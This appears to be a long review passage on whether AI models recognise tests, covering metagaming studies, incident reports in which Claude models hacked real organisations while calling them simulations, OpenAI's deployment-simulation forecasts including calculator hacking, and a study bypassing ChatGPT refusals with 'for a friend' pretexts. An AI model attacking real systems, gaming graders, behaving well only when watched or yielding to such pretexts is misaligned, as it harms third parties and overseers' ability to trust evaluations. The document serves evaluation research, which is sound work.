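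The percentage is the variance between the writers' average scores divided by the variance of all the scores. Suppose two models each wrote half of the sessions, with average scores of 0.4 and 0.6. Each average is 0.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between writers is 0.1², or 0.01. If the scores overall have a standard deviation of 0.3, the total variance is 0.09, and the writer accounts for 11% of it.

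If a benchmark takes its real conversations mostly from Claude and its tests mostly from GPT models, a judge could score well just by telling the two styles apart. To check whether the judge was relying on style, Li and colleagues kept only the user's first message from each session. When the judge saw that message with the original model's reply, the identity of that model accounted for 2.8% of the variance. When the judge wrote its own reply instead, this fell to 1.0%, so style explained most of the effect, and differences between the users' tasks explained less.

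The simplest remedy is to take the real transcripts from the same family of models as the judge. Where there are too few of these, Li and colleagues partly adjust each real transcript's score for the average and spread of its group. This raised the AUROC of six judges by 0.03 to 0.07 and brought it closer to the same-family result. Part of the gain may be an artefact, because the adjustment changes only the real transcripts' scores and can break ties in the judge's favour. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this adjustment.

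### Test scenarios against real coding sessions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tried to build tests that models could not tell from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They used Petri, a program in which a second model plays the user and makes up the output of every tool. Petri's invented tools and users were often implausible, so the institute inspected the requests Claude Code sends and copied its tools and instructions.

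For comparison, the researchers used their colleagues' Claude Code sessions. A model summarised the tasks in these sessions, and the simulator reran those tasks. If a model can tell a real session from a simulated one with the same kind of task, something in the simulated environment must be unrealistic. If it recognises only the sabotage scenarios, the task itself is more likely to have revealed the test.

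Three Claude models compared pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the simulated one. On ordinary tasks, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% correct, and most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy in a choice between two is comparable with AUROC, so 62% is a much better result for the tester than an AUROC of 0.89. Under the table's assumptions, it corresponds to a discovery rate of 11% and a measured error rate that is 93% of the real one. If a model scores reliably below 50%, it can distinguish the two kinds of session but mislabels them.

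The sabotage scenarios were still recognisable, and the models often pointed out that the work was more sensitive than in the real sessions. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable, and that it does no harm if real deployments include the same tasks, since the model would be just as suspicious there. In the formula above, f would then equal d. The argument works for tasks that are common in real use, but the institute thought models were probably not yet doing many of the high-stakes tasks it needed to test.

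The institute found no sabotage by these three models or by GPT-5. This is limited reassurance, because the Claude models could recognise the scenarios as tests and a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would notice.

### What models write about being tested

Models sometimes raise the possibility of a test without being asked. In AISI's scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. A model can mention the possibility without firmly believing it, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its reasoning.

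In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a broader behavior that they call metagaming. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For example, it may consider whether hidden checks will run on its code after it submits an answer. A model can metagame in real use as well as in a test, even if it is wrong about who is watching.

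During training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, OpenAI's o3 began to mention alignment tests more often. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On alignment tests that OpenAI had not used in training, the share of o3's answers that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, o3 never mentioned an alignment test, but metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test. In one alignment test, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning cannot fully explain the increase.

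The habit was also hard to detect with keyword searches. As training went on, terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" referred to imagined graders more often, and the researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts.

A model's internal activity offers another way to look for suspicion. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The researchers recorded the numbers inside the model as it read each prompt. The average difference between the two gave them a direction in the model's internal space. They then scored new prompts by how far they lay along it:

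score = (internal activity at the prompt's last token) · (direction)

At the best layer of each model, this score separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. But GPT-5.4 graded 3,000 answers from each model and found that at least 93.9% showed no awareness of being tested. The correlation between the internal score and GPT-5.4's grade stayed below 0.19. Pushing a model's internal activity towards the "evaluator" side, however, made it write about being tested more often.

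So a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. But the internal score may partly reflect how much a prompt looks like an exam, and picking the best of many layers makes the result look stronger than it is. The low correlation is also unsurprising when almost every answer is graded zero.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that change this awareness without changing the task. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signal for being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. The released version of o3 occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment", and OpenAI found that such reasoning affected how often the model misbehaved.

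Other results from the same model show that awareness may make little difference. In one test of whether o3 would falsify its answers, it filled in a private survey about possible upgrades and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which would refuse the upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. During training, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what the graders want, for example by assuming that it should follow every instruction.

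OpenAI compared o3 before its safety training with the version it released:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A high score will block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| The model is under pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the second row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still be thinking about graders without writing about them. OpenAI could not yet tell which. Only the first kind of good behavior would carry over to situations where the model thinks nobody is watching.

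Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that expects to be graded has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its surroundings are fake may decide that nothing it does can hurt anyone. Tests that a model recognises can therefore exaggerate its misbehaviour as well as hide it. A laboratory analyst who recognises a test sample is much less likely to perform worse as a result.

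Researchers also disagree about why models behave differently under observation. One explanation is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims to avoid correction. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that models may instead be giving researchers the interesting behaviour they seem to want. They note that some models misbehave even when they suspect a test, whereas a schemer should behave well. They also found that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of a test. They acknowledge that a clever schemer might not act on every clue, so scheming remains possible. Either cause would make test results unreliable when the model recognises the test.

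### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In 2026, several models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, where the task is to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the real internet.

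In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Throughout, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

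In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic treated this as an understandable error. It noted that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the target is real. By September, however, it thought that Claude's reasoning was biased, and that Anthropic had been wrong to rely so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

The new view rested partly on an experiment in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident, without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the output real after only 1% of its actions. It had called the output simulated after 72% and ignored the question after the rest. The gap overstates the model's bias somewhat, because the copies had not read the prompt's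 false assurance and were asked directly about each piece. Even so, the model explained away some very strong evidence.

Other experiments tested whether a correct belief would have changed what the model did. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. When a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

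Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

In another incident, an unreleased research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the situation was real. The model broke into several outside systems before it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the situation was real, and never did when the sentence stated that it was a simulation.

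Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which was mainly a failure to check permission. It generally recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Extra evidence that the company was real had no effect, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate of any contact with the site from about 69% to 23%.

AISI had a separate incident in July 2026 while testing Mythos 5 with internet access, which it had allowed deliberately, as was its normal practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the stranger to accept the code.

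Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

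Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that the attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models. A tester who relied on interviews would have missed much of the problem, because the models' answers about the attack were better than their behaviour.

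Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, did not attack, possibly in part because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Good behaviour in simulations becomes harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them.

Bad behaviour is also difficult to interpret. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing those results as harmless, because Mythos 5 made the same claim when its targets were real.

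Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that the model could not solve within the rules. Even realistic tests cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only in situations they do not reproduce.

### Whether hidden tests could make models doubt real situations

The chance of a hidden test may make laboratory technicians more careful, but a model that thinks any situation might be a test could wrongly conclude that the people it might harm do not exist. Frequent hidden tests could therefore lead models to make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

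How much doubt is reasonable depends on how rare the real situation is. Suppose a model handles a billion requests, and one in a million gives it a real opportunity to attack an outside company. That makes 1,000 real opportunities. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 such cases needs about 30,000 hidden ones. They would make up only 0.003% of all requests, but

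30,000 / (30,000 + 1,000) = 97%

of the opportunities to attack a company would be tests. A model that knew these numbers would be right to expect a test every time, even if each one looked perfectly real. Hidden tests of common tasks don't have this problem, because real requests would still far outnumber them.

A deployed model does not normally learn from the requests it handles, so it would have to learn about the hidden tests through training. A developer might train a later model on transcripts of the tests, or the training data might include articles and papers about the testing programme. Keeping the transcripts out of the training data would help, but a model could still learn about the tests from the articles and papers.

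When asked, models sometimes judge real use to be a test. In EvalDetectBench's comparison of writers, the judges' average score for real coding sessions was about 0.5, meaning about half of their answers pointed to a test. The questions themselves may have prompted this suspicion. Baek and colleagues invented interactions and tested models that were told they were talking to real users. The models still called between 15% and 55% of the interactions tests, but those answers were correct, so they aren't evidence that models doubt real use.

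Such doubts seem rare in ordinary use unless prompted. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These figures count only what the models wrote, and they cover mostly everyday work. A model might be far more suspicious in the rare situations where a mistake would do serious harm.

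More testing and training need not increase the doubt if developers reward the right response to it. Anthropic found that adding exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It did not measure how hidden tests affect deployed models. That would require comparing models trained with and without transcripts of such tests.

A model could also be unsure whether a situation is real and still act safely. But when Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely a target was to be real, it gave an estimate of 5%. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% and continued. Even if 1% were correct, a model that always continued at those odds would attack a real target in about 1 in 100 such cases.

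Giving a model a safe way to stop may also help. Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had broken. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

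## OpenAI's replay of real conversations to predict misbehaviour

A tester can make a test look real by reusing conversations that people have already had with a model. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI takes old ChatGPT conversations, removes an answer that the old model gave, and has the new model write its own. The share of bad answers is used to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how well it worked for models in the GPT-5 series.

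### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model answers that message in an imitation of the production system.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
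4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list and fixes a grading prompt for each one. A grader model applies the prompts, and the share of answers it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on production traffic from the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about train times and then about ticket prices. If OpenAI picks the second question to replay, it gives GPT-5.4 both questions and GPT-5.2's answer to the first. GPT-5.4 answers the second question, and a grader checks, for example, whether GPT-5.4 invented a search result.

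A blind test case goes into work that is already producing real results, whereas deployment simulation runs before release. No user sees the new answers, so a bad one misleads nobody. OpenAI also doesn't have to invent believable cases, which the Houston laboratory found so difficult. But the conversations have no known right answers, so OpenAI has to rely on the grader's judgement. The fifth step doesn't solve this problem, because a grader that misses half of all lies will do so both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

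The new model writes only one answer per conversation. Williams and colleagues tried longer simulations in preliminary experiments and found that they didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. A fault that builds up over a long conversation could still go undetected, because the old model wrote all the earlier answers.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

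Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other, Challenging Prompts, uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used it for release decisions, but it covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories.

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They first looked at the real rates the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome. The forecasts for the earlier models were entirely retrospective.

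This selection of GPT-5.4 results includes some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
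| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

### Whether rates would rise or fall

Challenging Prompts covers nine categories, so across three releases there were 27 cases in which to predict a rise or a fall. In 13 of them, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for about 84% of changes that large.

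The comparison with Challenging Prompts is closer than the percentages suggest. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and three of those concerned extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Still, a test that every model passes is not much use for forecasting, so the simulation deserves some credit for those three cases.

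Nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much, so a developer can act only on what the simulation predicts. By the published figures, it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in ten of those. In the 14 cases where the actual change was smaller, the simulation got the direction right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so both were close to guessing.

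### How close the rates were

Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

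Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. The researchers scored each forecast with a standard loss function. If the forecast is p and the real share of flagged answers is q, then

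loss = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals q. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. To test the difference, the researchers reversed the sign of the loss difference in every possible combination of categories, about a million in all. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual result did (a p-value of 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis.

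A few common categories largely determined this result. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed that gain. Without fabricated facts, it would have beaten the assumption of no change on average. The researchers had at first entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They corrected the mistake, although doing so raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

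The simulation beat the rate estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast that assumed no change was hard to improve on. The simulation's forecast was more accurate than that one in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. The main reason to make a forecast is to get warning of new problems, which assuming no change cannot provide.

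### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model does what earned high scores in training rather than what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour in advance. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

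For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance cannot explain the gap. If the researchers replayed all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, they found about three cases, when the real rate would have produced about 70. The real rate tripled, although someone relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear.

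An error like this has two possible sources. The imitation of the production system may be unrealistic, or users may talk to the new model about different things. To separate them, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. If x is the rate of calculator hacking in that replay, the total error splits into two factors:

35.2 / 1.7 = (35.2 / x) × (x / 1.7)

The first factor is the environment error, because the model and conversations are the same and only the surrounding system differs. The second is the traffic error, which comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations. According to the paper, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. So x was at most about 4.3, and the environment made calculator hacking at least eight times rarer than it should have been.

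The researchers suspect the main cause was that their sampling software differed from the production version, and they have since changed it. Calculator hacking requires a browser tool, so a replay with an unrealistic browser might give the model few opportunities to do it, but the paper does not establish that this happened.

Traffic error was smaller but harder to prevent. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of the variation within a deployment. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods, and they now think using only the latest ones would work better.

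The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit always catches a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out any new kind that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Nobody has shown that the audit is that reliable.

### Whether models recognise the replay

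Replayed conversations look much more like real use than ordinary evaluations do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own work as a test or real use. It identified 98.9–100% of the ordinary evaluations as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also called 5.38% of production traffic a test, mainly when users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

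By the formula given earlier, these rates would make the replay's measured error rate almost exactly right for a model that behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test. An ordinary evaluation of the same model would show only about 1% of its real errors. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about graders or oversight in only 0.12% of cases in production traffic, compared with 62–76% in tests of its alignment. The replay's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates on all three of the researchers' measures of awareness.

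However, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment. In a real forecast, the new model continues its predecessor's conversations, where the style of the answers may differ from its own.

Li and colleagues tested whether that kind of mismatch matters. Six models each took about 30 conversations from each of the six models and replaced up to nine of the last messages with their own. They then rated how much the conversations looked like tests. The original model's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores with no messages replaced, 11.3% with one and 9.9% with nine, which suggests that the clues were not mainly in the last answer. Even with nine messages replaced, a long coding session still contains many of the original model's messages.

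This finding matters less for OpenAI's own forecasts than it would for a company that tested its model on a competitor's conversations. The largest differences were between Claude and the other companies' models, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 affected the scores almost equally. OpenAI replays one GPT model's conversations using the next GPT model, so the change in style may be small.

### Replaying work that uses tools

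Coding agents are harder to replay because they run commands, edit files and use online services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Files and services may have changed since the original session. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the damage the forecast is meant to prevent.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with GPT-5.5 replacing GPT-5.4. They gave the model that imitated the tools four kinds of help:

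- It could see the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command, including any failure.
- It had the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed environment where it could run many commands for real.
- It could look up how tools had responded in other sessions.
- It could read from online services but not change anything on them.

OpenAI measured realism by asking GPT-5.4 which of two endings to the same session was real and which was simulated. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool imitator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

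A result near 50% could also mean the judge was not very good. In a later test with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. The model under test and the sessions had also changed, so a better judge may not fully explain the drop.

Unexpected events can make a model suspicious even in real work. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* said that two common triggers are tool errors and files that have changed since the model last read them. The simulator should therefore reproduce real failures without adding new ones.

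### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included some in April but called the process "still experimental". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI therefore did not complete the fifth step for an entire release. Running April's measurement procedure on GPT-5.5's production traffic should have made the comparison possible, which is why the method requires a fixed procedure.

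For its July forecasts, OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and that harmful answers about mental health would fall by a similar proportion. OpenAI counted a change as significant if it had less than a 10% chance of arising by luck. It did not adjust for testing about 20 categories, so up to two such changes could be false alarms.

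The simulation had improved. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. The simulated GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but after the miss with GPT-5.4, that result needs checking against production traffic before anyone relies on it.

For coding work inside OpenAI, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. The match between the prediction and the monitoring is some of the best evidence that the method works for agents. But some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction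 was not based purely on the old model's traffic.

### A public version for outside testers

Outside researchers, who cannot use private ChatGPT conversations, can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Its participants agreed to publication in return for free access. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent production data. When they used the WildChat rates to predict which of two models would behave better in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

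*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. The WildChat rates correlated with the production rates at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is too imprecise for setting a safety limit but may be enough to identify a common problem. In the replay, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although none of the old conversations could have contained it.

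WildChat works much less well for agents. In the six categories most closely related to agentic work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

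Public conversations do allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the program for simulated audits. The ranking from the WildChat answers and the ranking from Petri agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models.

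This agreement is hard to interpret because Petri's scenarios target serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday chat. Both may measure a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's overall scores may depend mainly on ordinary faults such as made-up facts. Sheahan and Carroll leave the question open, and acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

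### Privacy, graders and rare failures

Privacy rules limit which conversations OpenAI can replay. The main study used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files. People who opt out may use ChatGPT for more sensitive things, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

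OpenAI also removes identifying details from the conversations, which may confuse the graders. OpenAI suspected that this caused false alarms for fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 forecasts and may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

False alarms matter most when misbehaviour is rare, as with PCP in workplace drug testing. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 20,000 adds five cases per 100,000, which is more than the measured rate for extremism in GPT-5.4. Graders can also underestimate behaviour that their instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents by removing the description of a known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half as serious. Human reviewers mainly look at cases rated serious.

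The graders' dependence on private reasoning could become a bigger problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. Other tests suggest that Astra does behave better, but some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour the graders no longer detect.

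Detecting rare failures requires replaying more conversations than OpenAI has so far. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. The correction could weight the results for each group of conversations by that group's share of real traffic, as a laboratory can weight the results of its blind fingerprint tests by print quality.

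Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky, the model fails in one in 10,000 of those, and it never fails elsewhere. The overall failure rate is then one in 10 million, but replaying 30,000 risky conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. OpenAI would have to search about 30 million conversations to find that many, and would need to know what makes a conversation risky. If the failure depends on something only the new model can do, the old conversations may never trigger it.

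## Testing chatbots while posing as an ordinary user

Anyone with an account can test the live product, whereas replaying old conversations requires a company's records or a public collection of chats. The tester invents a persona, such as a worried patient or a bored teenager, signs up as that person and saves the chatbot's answers. This tests the whole service, including age checks, filters and hidden instructions that a test of the model alone would miss.

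### Three invented 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes such a test of ChatGPT. Researchers at the campaign group opened three free accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old in the United States. "Bridget" was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers kept the default settings, except that they stopped OpenAI from using the conversations for training.

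The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona, drawing partly on online self-harm forums, and spent up to two hours on each set. When ChatGPT suggested a next step that seemed likely to produce new harmful content, they accepted. When it refused, they said the question was for a friend or a presentation, which usually worked. They called an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour.

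ChatGPT gave Bridget, a test persona, advice about self-harm within two minutes of registration and wrote suicide notes for her after 72 minutes. Of the 60 prompts, 45 led to a harmful answer. ChatGPT accepted the birthdates without checking them and never asked for proof of a parent's consent, although OpenAI's terms require consent for users under 18.

The researchers then sent each prompt 20 times through OpenAI's API, using the version of GPT-4o closest to the one in the app. One researcher graded the 1,200 answers, a second checked the grades and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 of the answers (53%) harmful. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

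Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. In a story carried by PBS, they reported that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. Global News, which ran the same story, quotes OpenAI as saying it was still refining how the chatbot recognises and responds to sensitive situations.

### What the 53% measures

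The 53% figure comes from requests sent through the API, not from the fake teenagers' accounts. API requests have no registered age, and only one of the 60 prompts mentions a 13-year-old. Vilcarino (2025), writing in Education Week, attributed the 1,200 answers to the conversations with the fake teenagers, an easy mistake because the report's summary presents the two sets of results together.

The 1,200 answers are also worth far fewer than 1,200 independent ones. Through the API, 24 of the prompts never produced a harmful answer in 20 attempts. All 638 harmful answers therefore came from the other 36 prompts, which ChatGPT answered harmfully 89% of the time (638 out of 720). Repeating a prompt mostly produced the same verdict again. From these totals, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was at least about 0.75. The correction for clustered errors, with 20 answers per prompt,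 gives

1,200 / (1 + 19 × 0.75) ≈ 80

The study provides about as much information as 80 answers to 80 different prompts, and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The researchers would have learned more from 600 prompts sent twice each.

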